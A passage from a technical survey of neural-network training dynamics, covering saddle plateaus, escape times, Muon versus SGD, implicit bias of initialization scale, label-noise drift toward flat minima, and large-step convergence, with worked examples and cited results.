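| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

One unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent, so with η = 0.01 the last entry is 50 million steps. The drop itself is quick. With three matrices and ε = 0.01, learning the first tenth of s takes about 98 units of time, and going from one tenth to nine tenths takes only 2 more. That second stage takes about as long with two matrices.

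The difference arises because the saddle at the origin is strict for two matrices and non-strict for three or more. A three-weight network can also start near a strict saddle, such as (1, 0, 0). Its half-learning time from (1, 0.01, 0.01) is only about 4.4.

Depth does not always slow learning so much. When Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices on the MNIST digits, using the best step size for each depth, the number of steps levelled off as depth grew. They fixed the initial product u₀ at 0.001, so the initial weights grew with depth, from about 0.03 with two matrices to about 0.93 with 99, which is far from the origin. Networks that started from random orthogonal matrices also took a number of steps that did not depend on depth. Networks that started from Gaussian matrices of the usual scale took longer as they got deeper, because a product of many such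 matrices has a few large singular values and many tiny ones. Most directions then begin close to a saddle even though no single weight matrix is small.

### Why the PL inequality does not predict the wait

Along gradient flow, the loss falls at a relative rate of twice the PL ratio, so the ratio is small on plateaus. In the first table, it starts at 0.0002, rises above 1 during the first drop in loss, falls to 0.03 near the saddle with loss 0.5, and climbs towards 2 at the end.

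A convergence guarantee requires one constant μ that holds throughout the run, and here the largest possible μ is 0.0002. This value guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of ten within about 5,800 units of time, but the run takes 2.2. For three weights that start at 0.01 and a target of s = 1, the largest possible μ is 3 × 10⁻⁸, which guarantees the same reduction within 38 million units, while the actual time is about 100.

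As with x² + 3sin²x, these bounds use the rate at the slowest moment for the whole run, and here that moment is the start, near the saddle. The length of the plateau depends on how fast the ratio grows from there. With two weights the ratio is 2a², which grows exponentially from the start. With three it is 3a⁴, which hardly changes until the plateau is nearly over. For every ε > 0, both runs satisfy a PL inequality with a positive constant and eventually converge exponentially, but the plateau becomes arbitrarily long as ε goes to zero.

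### From saddle to saddle

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) propose that if the initial weights are small enough, training moves from the neighbourhood of one saddle to the next, and the product matrix gains rank at each move until the run reaches a global minimum.

The distance from the starting point to a saddle depends on the network's width w and the variance of its initial weights, w^(−γ). For γ below 1, the regime of the wide-network theorems, a very wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. For γ above 1, it starts close to a saddle and far from every global minimum. With γ = 2, for instance, making the network 100 times as wide brings the starting point 10 times closer to a saddle. In experiments with four weight matrices and widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, the plateaus disappeared with increasing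 width for γ below 1, grew longer for γ above 1, and kept roughly the same length at γ = 1.

To study the second regime, Jacot and colleagues fix the width and multiply random starting weights by a factor α that goes to zero. They prove that the flow leaves the origin along the path of a network with a single unit per layer and arrives near a saddle of rank one. This takes time of order ln(1/α) for two matrices and α^(−(L−2)) for L matrices, so random starts follow the same law as the equal weights above. The theorem holds with probability 1 for up to three matrices. For more than three, they prove it only with probability at least ½, because they could not rule out that the flow gets stuck at the origin.

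They proved only this first move. The rest of the sequence is a conjecture, and two problems stand in the way of a proof. First, a random start rules out an unfavourable direction at the origin, but a run might still approach the rank-one saddle from one. Second, the later saddles in deep networks have a different shape, with positive curvature in some directions and none in others. Zhang and colleagues report that the whole sequence has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, whose weight matrices are zero off the diagonal, and for starts that already line up with the data.

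### Other architectures add one unit at a time

Zhang and colleagues extend this account to networks with activations, convolutions and attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions in a text. They measure the complexity of the function a network currently computes by the number of units needed to compute it, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

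| Architecture | What each stage adds |
|---|---|
| Linear network | one rank of the product matrix |
| ReLU network | one kink in the function it computes |
| Convolutional network | one kernel |
| Self-attention | one head |

Two facts about the gradient explain why such stages can exist. First, any critical point of a narrow network is also present in every wider network of the same type, for example with the added units' weights all set to zero. The best solution with one unit is therefore also a critical point of a network with a hundred units, where it is usually a saddle. Second, the gradient preserves certain relations between units. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal, and a unit with zero weights often stays at zero. A run that starts with such a relation always behaves like a run of a narrower network, and a run that starts close to one can follow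 the narrower network for a long time, up to that network's best solution, which is the next saddle.

Runs stay close to a narrower network for different reasons in different architectures. In a linear network, this happens because of the data. Distinct singular values make the weights of all units grow along one direction at a time, as in the example with σ = (3, 1). In linear self-attention, a simplified form without the usual softmax normalisation, it happens because of the random start. The output of a head is a product of three kinds of weight, so a head grows roughly like v′ = v², the equation of the three-matrix network near the origin. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the smaller has only reached 0.08 when the larger reaches 1. Under v′ = v, it would have reached 0.9.

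This difference leads to separate predictions for the data and for the start, and simulations by Zhang and colleagues agree with them.

- Making all singular values equal removes every plateau of a linear network except the one at the origin, because the network then learns all directions together. In linear self-attention the plateaus become shorter but remain.
- Adding units hardly changes the loss curve of a linear network. Adding heads shortens the plateaus of linear self-attention, because with more random draws the largest initial values lie closer together.
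- Larger random weights shorten the plateaus in both architectures.
- Large weights of low rank put a linear network far from any saddle but close to the behaviour of a narrow network. The loss then falls exponentially at first and reaches its plateaus later. A fast start therefore does not mean that no saddle lies ahead.

When networks with 1,000 hidden units were trained to tell two MNIST digits apart, the loss plateaued twice, and the second plateau was longer for digits that are hard to distinguish. The singular value that governs the second plateau in the linear network is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 and 1.38 for 3 and 5, so the theory predicts a plateau almost three times as long for 3 and 5. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input on to later layers unchanged, shortened the plateaus of four-layer networks. The weights of the bypassed layers can stay near zero while the other layers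 learn, so the network behaves like one with two or three layers.

Their analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks that are linear or quadratic in the weights of each unit. They conjecture that the same mechanism operates in ReLU networks as in linear ones, because ReLU is piecewise linear. A tanh network also starts by growing along one direction, because the hyperbolic tangent is almost linear near zero. But proportional weights do not stay proportional under this activation, and the theory does not predict what happens after the first drop.

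In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) determine how training can leave a saddle in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Every descending path from the saddle changes the weights of what they call escape neurons. In a network with a single output, these are units with an output weight of zero that could reduce the remaining error if their input weights changed direction slightly. A critical point without escape neurons is a local minimum. They also show that in single-output networks the loss falls quadratically along some direction from every saddle, as it does at the strict saddles of smooth functions. Training such a network may still end at a spurious minimum.

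Training may also end at a solution that performs worse on new data than one it passed earlier. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) describes runs of two million steps in a very small network with 100 training examples. The runs first approached a plateau, then moved slowly among nearly optimal states, and finally left these for a solution that overfits. When the training targets contained noise, the training error also stayed flat near the optimum, so someone looking only at the error curve could have concluded that training had converged.

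### The first escape in deep nonlinear networks

The escape times by depth carry over to nonlinear networks, with one change. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, consider smooth activations that are zero at zero and increasing there, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and networks with one output. Only the first r layers start at the small scale ε, while the others start at ordinary size. The time to the first escape is then of order

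- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3,

where Γ is the length of the average of yx over the data, for inputs x and answers y. It measures how strongly the answers correlate linearly with the inputs. The total number of layers affects only the constant factor. A ten-layer network with two small layers waits about as long as a two-layer network, which is the nonlinear counterpart of the start at (1, 0.01, 0.01).

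A chain of single weights shows where the exponent comes from. If r weights equal w and the product of all the others is κ, then w′ ≈ κΓw^(r−1) while w is small, and integrating this gives the three cases. In a linear network, the conservation law keeps the small layers balanced, so they grow together. A smooth activation φ breaks the law, and Rawal and DeWeese show that the resulting error depends on zφ′(z) − φ(z). For the hyperbolic tangent, this is about −⅔z³, which is very small near the saddle. They prove that the accumulated error stays negligible until the escape. In simulations with r from 1 to 6, they fitted the constant factor at one value of ε, and the resulting predictions closely matched the escape times at the other values.

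The theorem applies only when Γ is positive, so it gives no escape time if the answers have no linear correlation with the inputs, as when y = x² and x is symmetric around zero. It also covers only the first escape. With one output, if a target is made up of several features, they all contribute to a single growing signal and leave the saddle together.

### Noise does not remove the plateaus

In these networks, the random batches of SGD give a run no push off the saddle at the origin. Suppose that a two-weight network receives random inputs x of variance 1 with targets sx. The gradient for one example with respect to a is −(s − ab)bx², which is zero for every x when b is zero. The noise in the product u = ab is proportional to u(s − u), so it vanishes at the saddle and at the solution and is largest when u = s/2.

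In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) derive a stochastic equation of this kind for each singular value at any depth, assuming the weights are balanced and aligned with the data. The noise along each singular direction peaks before the network has fully learned that direction. If the training labels contain no errors, the noise then dies out and the weights settle at the same solution as gradient flow. Label errors keep the weights fluctuating around that solution. In experiments with a six-layer network and five singular values, SGD learned the singular values in the same order as gradient descent but took longer to learn each one. The qualitative predictions also held when the initial weights lacked the assumed balance and alignment.

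### Optimisers that avoid the saddles

Gradient descent is slow near a saddle because its steps are proportional to the gradient, which is small there. Muon, an optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4, takes steps whose size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. It decomposes the gradient of each weight matrix as USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values, and steps along −UVᵀ, so all the non-zero singular values of the step are equal.

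Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, analyse Muon without momentum on the two-matrix problem. Once the weights line up with the target, a and b both grow by η per step until their product reaches the target singular value s. Starting from a = b = 0.01 with η = 0.01, Muon therefore takes about 99 steps for s = 1 and about 172 for s = 3. It learns the smaller singular value first, and the loss never plateaus. Starting from a millionth instead of 0.01 adds only one step.

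*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that Muon's speed need not fall as it approaches a critical point. A small PL constant therefore does not slow Muon down, because the constant bounds the size of the gradient, which Muon discards. For the same reason, with a fixed step size η, the weights jump back and forth across the solutions at the end of training and never settle, so η has to shrink. Rhee and colleagues show that halving it at every step is enough once the weights are close to a solution. Muon can also get trapped by a bad starting point. For example, starting from (−α, α) with η = 2α, it jumps to (α, −α) and back forever.

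Skipping the saddles also removes the gradual order of learning. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, prove that a simplified Muon trains all the heads of a linear attention model at the same time, whereas gradient flow trains them one after another. They then looked for tasks where this does harm. In one, a linear network translates from seven input formats to seven output formats, all encoding the same four items. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD found a rank-four solution that also worked for the other 35, while the simplified Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the rest.

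In another experiment, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, but not with Muon, it could also count in steps of −2, which were not in the training data, almost as well as in steps of 2.

The gradual order is not always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues added to each MNIST image a single pixel whose position gave away the digit, then tested the network on images without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer and did better than Muon, but when the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and did worse. All these networks are small, and no one has yet compared the two optimizers at the scale of large language models, where training with plain SGD is too unstable.

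## Which global minimum small steps reach

Networks with equal training loss can differ in their weights and in the functions they compute. In the two-weight network, every minimum multiplies its input by ab = 1, so all minima compute the same function. They differ only in the scale of their weights and in sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which equals a² + b² on the curve ab = 1. When there are fewer data points than unknowns, the minima also compute different functions, as in the regression with features (1, 1).

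Models that fit the same training data exactly can make different predictions on new inputs. Suppose a linear model predicts β₁u₁ + β₂u₂, and its only training example has features (1, 2) and answer 2. Every pair with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits this example exactly. The fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, |β₁| + |β₂|, is (0, 1). The fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, is (0.4, 0.8). For the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 0.4, and the training example can't determine which prediction is better.

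### How the start decides

In the two-weight network, the conserved imbalance D = a² − b² and the sign of a + b determine where gradient flow ends. The sharpness at that point is √(D² + 4). Gradient flow from (3, 0) reaches a minimum with sharpness 9.2, while gradient flow from (0.2, 0.1) reaches one with sharpness 2.0.

For the regression example, gradient flow on β₁ and β₂ from (0, 0) moves only in the direction (1, 2) and ends at (0.4, 0.8). A different parameterisation of the same linear model can end at a different point. A diagonal linear network gives each coefficient its own pair of weights, βᵢ = aᵢbᵢ. Suppose every aᵢ starts at A and every bᵢ at 0, so the network initially predicts 0. Let r be the answer minus the prediction, and let the loss be ½r².

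1. The flow is aᵢ′ = r·uᵢ·bᵢ and bᵢ′ = r·uᵢ·aᵢ, so aᵢ + bᵢ grows at the relative rate r·uᵢ and aᵢ − bᵢ shrinks at the same rate.
2. Let R be the integral of r over time. Then aᵢ + bᵢ = A·exp(uᵢR) and aᵢ − bᵢ = A·exp(−uᵢR).
3. The product of the two weights is therefore βᵢ = (A²/2) sinh(2uᵢR).

Both coefficients share R, and training ends when R is large enough for an exact fit. The last column of the table gives 5A², a lower bound on the PL ratio ½‖∇f‖²/f throughout the run. The bound holds because aᵢ² + bᵢ² never falls below A².

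| A | β₁, also the prediction for (1, 0) | β₂ | PL constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.342 | 0.829 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.141 | 0.929 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.975 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 0.0005 |

If A is large, the bᵢ need to move only a little and the aᵢ hardly change, so the network behaves like ordinary regression and ends close to the ℓ2 fit. If A is small, R has to become large, where the hyperbolic sine grows exponentially. The coefficient with the larger feature then reaches order 1 while the other is still about A/2, and the result is close to the ℓ1 fit. Every run in the table satisfies a PL inequality, and the starting points with the largest constants lead to the ℓ2 fit.

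Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved the general version. For any data, if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one that minimises Σᵢ q(4βᵢ/A²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z this function is close to z²/4, which gives the ℓ2 norm. For large z it grows like |z| ln|z|, which is nearly proportional to |z| and gives the ℓ1 norm. The first extreme is called the kernel regime, because the tangent kernel stays almost constant there, and the second is called the rich limit.

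The rich limit can be hard to reach. If the features are (1, 1.1) and the answer is 1.1, the ℓ1 fit is again (0, 1), but A = 0.01 still gives β₁ ≈ 0.29. Getting β₁ down to 0.01 requires A ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that the need for scales this small explains why the limit is rarely clear in matrix factorisation experiments. In diagonal networks with three or more layers, a much larger scale is enough.

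The difference matters most for sparse problems, in which only a small number k of the d coefficients are non-zero. With Gaussian inputs, the ℓ1 fit needs on the order of k ln d examples to predict well, whereas the ℓ2 fit needs on the order of d. A small starting scale therefore helps prediction, but it also puts the weights near the saddle at the origin, where training stalls. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the best scale is the largest one that still generalises. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the standard starting scales lay at the edge of the kernel regime. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026), transformers that learned modular arithmetic had larger gains in generalisation near the point of exact fit when their output scale was smaller.

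The relative sizes of the starting weights also affect which minimum is reached. If a₁ starts twice as large as a₂ and both are large, the coefficients are proportional to the squared starting weights times the features. The fit is then (1, 0.5), and the prediction for (1, 0) is 1. This effect disappears in the small-scale limit of a two-layer network. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the ratio between input and output weights matters too, since a network can stay in the kernel regime with a tiny product aᵢbᵢ if the two weights are unequal enough.

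### The path to the smallest ℓ1 fit

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the whole path of a two-layer diagonal network as the starting scale goes to zero. The force on each coefficient βᵢ is the integral over training time of the negative gradient of the loss with respect to βᵢ. The coefficient stays negligible until its force reaches a threshold of order ln(1/A), in either the positive or negative direction. In the example above, the forces grow in the ratio 1 : 2, so the force on β₂ reaches the threshold when the force on β₁ is halfway there. β₂ then jumps to 1, the error vanishes and the forces stop growing.

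With more data the run makes several jumps. Between jumps it stays at a saddle where the loss is as low as it can be with some coefficients held at zero. Pesme and Flammarion give an example in which the only exact fit is (−0.2, 2). The run visits (0, 0), (0.2, 0), (0, 1.6) and finally (−0.2, 2). The first coefficient becomes positive, returns to zero and then becomes negative. It cannot change sign directly because its accumulated force has to move from the positive threshold to the negative one, and the coefficient is zero while that happens. The number of active coefficients can therefore fall as well as rise. If there are many exact fits, the run ends at the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The theorem's only assumption about the data is that the features are in general position, which holds with probability one for random continuous data.

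In deeper networks, the direction of the starting weights matters even as their scale goes to zero. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient flow then minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm whose weights depend on that direction. The paper explains the norm's weights by how long each coefficient takes to become large. That time is a distance, set by the coefficient's starting weights, divided by a speed, set by how strongly its feature correlates with the answers. If three weights with product β₁ all start near w, the distance is about 1/w. In the one-datum example, β₂ is twice as fast. If the weights of β₁ start more than twice as large as those of β₂, β₁ becomes large first however small all the weights are, and the network ends at (2, 0), where it predicts 2 for the input (1, 0). With two layers, the corresponding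 time is logarithmic in the starting scale, so a fixed ratio between the starts makes no difference in the limit. Woodworth and colleagues' theorem that deep diagonal networks also reach the plain ℓ1 fit covers only starts in which all weights are equal.

These results concern the squared loss. With classification losses, the weights grow without limit, so their starting scale eventually becomes negligible. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that infinitely long training always reaches the rich solution, however large the initial weights are.

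### Label noise moves the run along the minima

Gradient flow stops as soon as it reaches the minimiser set S, but SGD keeps moving there if the labels are noisy. Suppose that each step of training on the two-weight network uses the target 1 + ξ in place of 1, where ξ is a fresh random error with mean zero and variance σ². Let e = ab − 1 − ξ be the error in that step. A step of size η changes the imbalance and the sum exactly as follows:

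D → D(1 − η²e²), a + b → (a + b)(1 − ηe).

Without label noise, D barely changes. With it, e² continues to average at least σ², so D keeps shrinking and the weights drift along the curve ab = 1 towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the flattest minima. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) gives the rate at which D shrinks near these points as η²σ²/(1 − η) per step. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, a run close to the curve gets ten times closer to it in a little over 100 steps, but D takes about 23,000 steps to shrink tenfold. Noise therefore erases the effect of the starting imbalance, but the branch the weights end up on still depends on the starting sign of a + b, which can change only if a single error exceeds 1/η.

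Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, observed this drift in a network that learns to copy its input from noisy examples. In one dimension this is the two-weight network, and their runs quickly reached the hyperbola and then moved slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). They explain the drift with a modified loss, the original loss plus η/4 times the mean squared norm of the batch gradient, whose gradient flow SGD follows to first order in η. The original loss is constant on S, so only the added term, here proportional to a² + b², separates the minima.

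*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) proves a general theorem, assuming that S is a smooth surface, that the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to S, and that gradient flow from nearby points ends on S. The curvature assumption is equivalent to a PL inequality near each point of S, by Rebjock and Boumal's result. The mechanism has two time scales.

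1. Perpendicular to S, the noise pushes the parameters away and the gradient pulls them back. They fluctuate at a distance of order √η and settle into this pattern within about 1/η steps.
2. The gradient is not exactly linear in the displacement. Its second-order part does not average to zero over the fluctuations, and it leaves a steady velocity of order η² along S.
3. No force along S opposes this velocity, so after about 1/η² steps the parameters have moved a distance that does not shrink with η.

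Li and colleagues isolate the slow motion by tracking the end-point map, which stays constant under gradient flow and so is unaffected by the fast pull towards S. They prove that, in the limit of small η, SGD with label noise follows a gradient flow on S that lowers the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. For the two-weight network, the theorem implies that D decays like e^(−σ²η²k) after k steps, which matches the direct calculation. The work builds on an earlier analysis by Blanc and colleagues that covered only η^(−1.6) steps, over which the drift is negligible for small η.

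For the diagonal network, the drift changes the predictions. The trace of the Hessian at an exact fit of the one-datum example is at least 2(|β₁| + 4|β₂|), where the weights 1 and 4 are the squared features. Its minimum is 8 at the ℓ1 fit (0, 1) and 4 at (2, 0). Gradient flow from A = 0.1 ends at about (0.05, 0.98). Continuing from there with SGD at η = 0.01 and σ = 1 gives coefficients of roughly (0.8, 0.6) after 30,000 steps and (1.9, 0.05) after 50,000. The prediction for the input (1, 0) rises from 0.05 to 1.9, while the loss on the true answer stays close to zero.

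With many random inputs, the squared features average out, so all the weights are nearly equal and the flattest fit is also the sparse one. Li and colleagues prove that SGD with label noise then recovers a k-sparse vector using on the order of k ln d examples, starting from almost any initialization, including a very large one. Gradient descent in the kernel regime cannot do this, because its expected squared error is at least (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the true vector. For n = 2,000 examples and d = 10,000 coefficients, that is 80% of the squared length.

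Li and colleagues prove a PL inequality for the slow flow along S, which shows that the drift converges. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves another for the training loss, which shows that the networks it studies reach S exponentially fast before the drift begins.

### When noise leads to sharper minima

The drift favours flat minima because the label noise in these examples is strongest in the directions of strongest curvature. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show that this alignment is easily lost. They analyse deep linear networks with several outputs and assume that SGD selects the global minimum where the gradient fluctuates least. This minimum is the flattest one if the label noise is equally strong in every output, but it can be arbitrarily sharp otherwise.

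A network with two weight matrices that learns to copy two numbers illustrates the effect. Arditi and colleagues derive that the singular values of its first matrix are the fourth roots of the noise variances. When the variances are both 1, the trace of the Hessian is 8, the smallest possible value. When they are 1.98 and 0.02, the network still computes the identity function and the total noise is the same, but the trace is about 18.7.

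Xu, Beneventano and colleagues found the same tendency in fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, where more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening. The theory assumes that SGD minimises the modified loss. Arditi and colleagues say they do not prove convergence to the minimisers of this loss, although their trained networks closely match the predictions. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), also treats the preference for flat solutions as dependent on the model.

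Noise can also act before the loss reaches zero. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a network on the MNIST digits with SGD and, from various points in training, continued with full-batch gradient descent, which descends into the nearest valley. Continuations from later points reached flatter valleys that generalised better, so SGD had been moving between valleys early in training. However, Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues on convolutional networks and transformers, in which runs that switched from high to low noise ended at the same solution as runs with low noise throughout. This suggests that the noise hardly matters in some settings.

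### Branches of minima in nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks have minima of both kinds, some that differ only in their parameters and some that differ in function. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks that learn from a smaller network of the same type. Their example has two exponential units,

a₁e^(w₁·u) + a₂e^(w₂·u),

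with two-dimensional inputs u, so there are six parameters. The target is a single unit ce^(v·u). The parameters that reproduce it exactly form three branches.

| Branch | Parameters | Dimension | Separate from other exact fits with | Convergence nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units share the work | w₁ = w₂ = v, a₁ + a₂ = c | 1 | 5 examples | slower than exponential |
| The first unit does it | a₁ = c, w₁ = v, a₂ = 0, w₂ free | 2 | 4 examples | exponential |
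| The second unit does it | a₂ = c, w₂ = v, a₁ = 0, w₁ free | 2 | 4 examples | exponential |

With fewer than six examples, the network usually also has exact fits that compute a different function. Once there are enough examples, each branch is separated from these fits, and gradient flow that starts close enough to a branch recovers the target function, even under a small disturbance. This takes fewer examples than the network has parameters, so an over-parameterised network can recover its target, but only if it starts near the right branch.

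The Łojasiewicz exponent differs between the branches. At a typical point of the branches where one unit produces the whole output, the Hessian has four positive eigenvalues, one for each direction away from the branch, and the PL inequality holds nearby. On the shared branch, the Hessian has only three positive eigenvalues for five directions away from the branch, so the PL inequality fails there, for the same reason as in Safran and colleagues' split ReLU units.

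Degenerate minima of this sort may also hold SGD in place. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a blog post, argues that near a critical point the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian, so there is no noise in directions without curvature. If a model should output 0 and computes ab, every point with b = 0 is a minimum. Label noise still moves b, and once b is non-zero the noisy steps gradually shrink a, so the run drifts to the origin, the most degenerate point. If the model computes ab² instead, both of its derivatives, b² and 2ab, are zero on the line b = 0, so a run on that line receives neither a gradient nor noise and stays where it is. In the post's simulations of one- and two-dimensional losses, runs moved slowly to the most degenerate point in the first situation and got stuck in the second. The post warns that these models are far from real networks, which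 also rarely train until they reach a critical point.

### How long practical networks remember their start

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting scale still matters after ordinary training. They trained residual networks, which have skip connections, to classify the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The main experiment used a nine-layer network and tested every combination of 25 scales for the random starting weights (from 0.1 to 2.5), five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs. Every run began with a step size of 0.001, which decayed over 300 epochs. Their measure, initialization memory, is the gap in mean test accuracy between the best and the worst starting scale.

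With plain SGD and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, so the difference could not have been detected from the training data.

| Training procedure, batches of 128 | Memory in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 |
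| SGD, step size 0.01, L2 penalty 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, step size 0.001 | 4.0 |
| SGD, step size 0.1, with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation | 0.0 |

Extending the first procedure to 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged. The last procedure, a standard recipe, reached the highest test accuracy, 94.2%.

Das and colleagues attribute these differences to the imbalance of the two-weight network. Over K steps with batches of size b, SGD noise erases the imbalance by an amount of order η²K/b, while an L2 penalty of strength λ erases it by an amount of order ηλK. Adam breaks the conservation law even at first order, so its amount is of order ηK. For the first row of the table, the SGD amount is 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. With batches of 16 and a step size of 0.01, it is about 4.7, and the memory fell to 9.7 points, from 22.8 at the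 smaller step size. Reaching 4.7 with batches of 128 and a constant step size of 0.001 would take nearly two million epochs. The L2 penalty shows a similar threshold. An amount of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, and an amount of 4.7 left a gap of less than one point.

The formulas are proved only for linear networks, and Das and colleagues present them as a way to organise the data. Batch normalisation also confounds the experiment. Because it rescales each layer's output, multiplying a normalised layer's weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged but makes each SGD step c² times smaller relative to the weights. Large initial weights therefore also act like a small learning rate, and part of the gap may reflect slower movement through parameter space. In the 56- and 110-layer networks, large initial weights increasingly prevented SGD from fitting the training data at all, so the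 gap there reflects both which minimum SGD reached and whether it reached one.

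## Large steps: when the minimum reached cannot be predicted

Every convergence guarantee so far concerns either gradient flow or small steps. The PL rate, for example, holds only for η below 2/L. Above this limit, gradient descent may never converge, even on a function whose only critical point is its global minimum. On a loss with many minima, large steps also change which minimum gradient descent reaches, sometimes unpredictably.

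### A minimum that repels gradient descent

The function x² + 3sin²x satisfies the global PL condition, and its curvature at the minimum is 8. Close to 0, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by about 1 − 8η. If η is above ¼, this factor is below −1, so each step crosses the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.3, a run from x = 3 passes through 1.45, 0.37 and −0.46, and from the sixth step on it alternates between points within 0.01 of 0.6 and −0.6. The slope at 0.6 is about 4, so a step has length about 1.2, which is the distance between the two points. The loss stays at about 1.3 because the steps are too long, even though the gradient is as large as the PL condition requires.

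The same calculation works at any minimum. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηλ, which shrinks it only if λ is below 2/η. If the minimum's sharpness, its largest Hessian eigenvalue, is above 2/η, gradient descent therefore converges to it only from exceptional starting points, such as those from which a step lands exactly on it.

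### Two weights and a growing step size

The minima of the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² have sharpness a² + b², which is at least 2. Gradient flow from (2, 0.25) ends at a minimum with sharpness 4.42, which is unstable for gradient descent if the step size η is above 2/4.42 ≈ 0.45. Gradient descent from the same start still converges for η up to about 0.89, so for η above 0.45 it must end at a flatter minimum.

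| Step size | Stable minima have sharpness below | End point | Sharpness there |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient flow | no limit | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | 5 | (1.97, 0.51) | 4.16 |
| 0.5 | 4 | (1.71, 0.59) | 3.25 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | (1.27, 0.79) | 2.24 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | (1.01, 0.99) | 2.00 |
| 0.82 | 2.44 | (−0.99, −1.01) | 2.00 |
| 0.87 | 2.30 | (0.94, 1.07) | 2.02 |
| 0.9 | 2.22 | none, the run diverges | |

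Up to η = 0.8, larger steps lead to flatter minima. Each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so overshooting shrinks it as long as η|ab − 1| stays below √2. With η = 0.6, the loss first climbs from 0.125 to 0.68, and the imbalance falls from 3.94 to 1.00 over the whole run.

Beyond η = 0.8, the run may change branches. Each step multiplies a + b by 1 − η(ab − 1), which is positive when steps are small. On the second step, this factor is 0.036 for η = 0.8 and −0.025 for η = 0.82, so with η = 0.82 the sum changes sign and the run crosses to the other branch. With η = 0.87, the sum changes sign twice and the run returns to the original branch.

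### The exact critical step size

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the step size at which convergence stops. For the two-weight network, let s be the value of a² + b² at the start. The critical step size is then the smaller of 1 and

8 / (s + √(s² − 16(ab − 1))).

For almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to a global minimum if η is below the critical value and to no minimum if η is above it. Starting from (2, 0.25), the critical value is 0.888. The critical value is at most 1 because, by the stability rule, even the flattest minima are unstable when η is above 1.

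The proof tracks the denominator of this formula, computed from the current weights. Below the critical step size, the denominator never increases, even on steps where the loss does. It equals twice the sharpness at a minimum, so it is below 4/η at a stable minimum, while a run converges if the denominator starts below 8/η. The two limits for the start (2, 0.25), 0.45 and 0.89, therefore differ by a factor of about two.

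For a fixed η below 1, the starts that converge fill the ellipse

a² + b² < 4/η + η(ab − 1),

except for a set of measure zero. The ellipse has a smooth boundary, so it is easy to tell whether a start will converge. Near the boundary, it is much harder to tell where.

### Starts that can end anywhere

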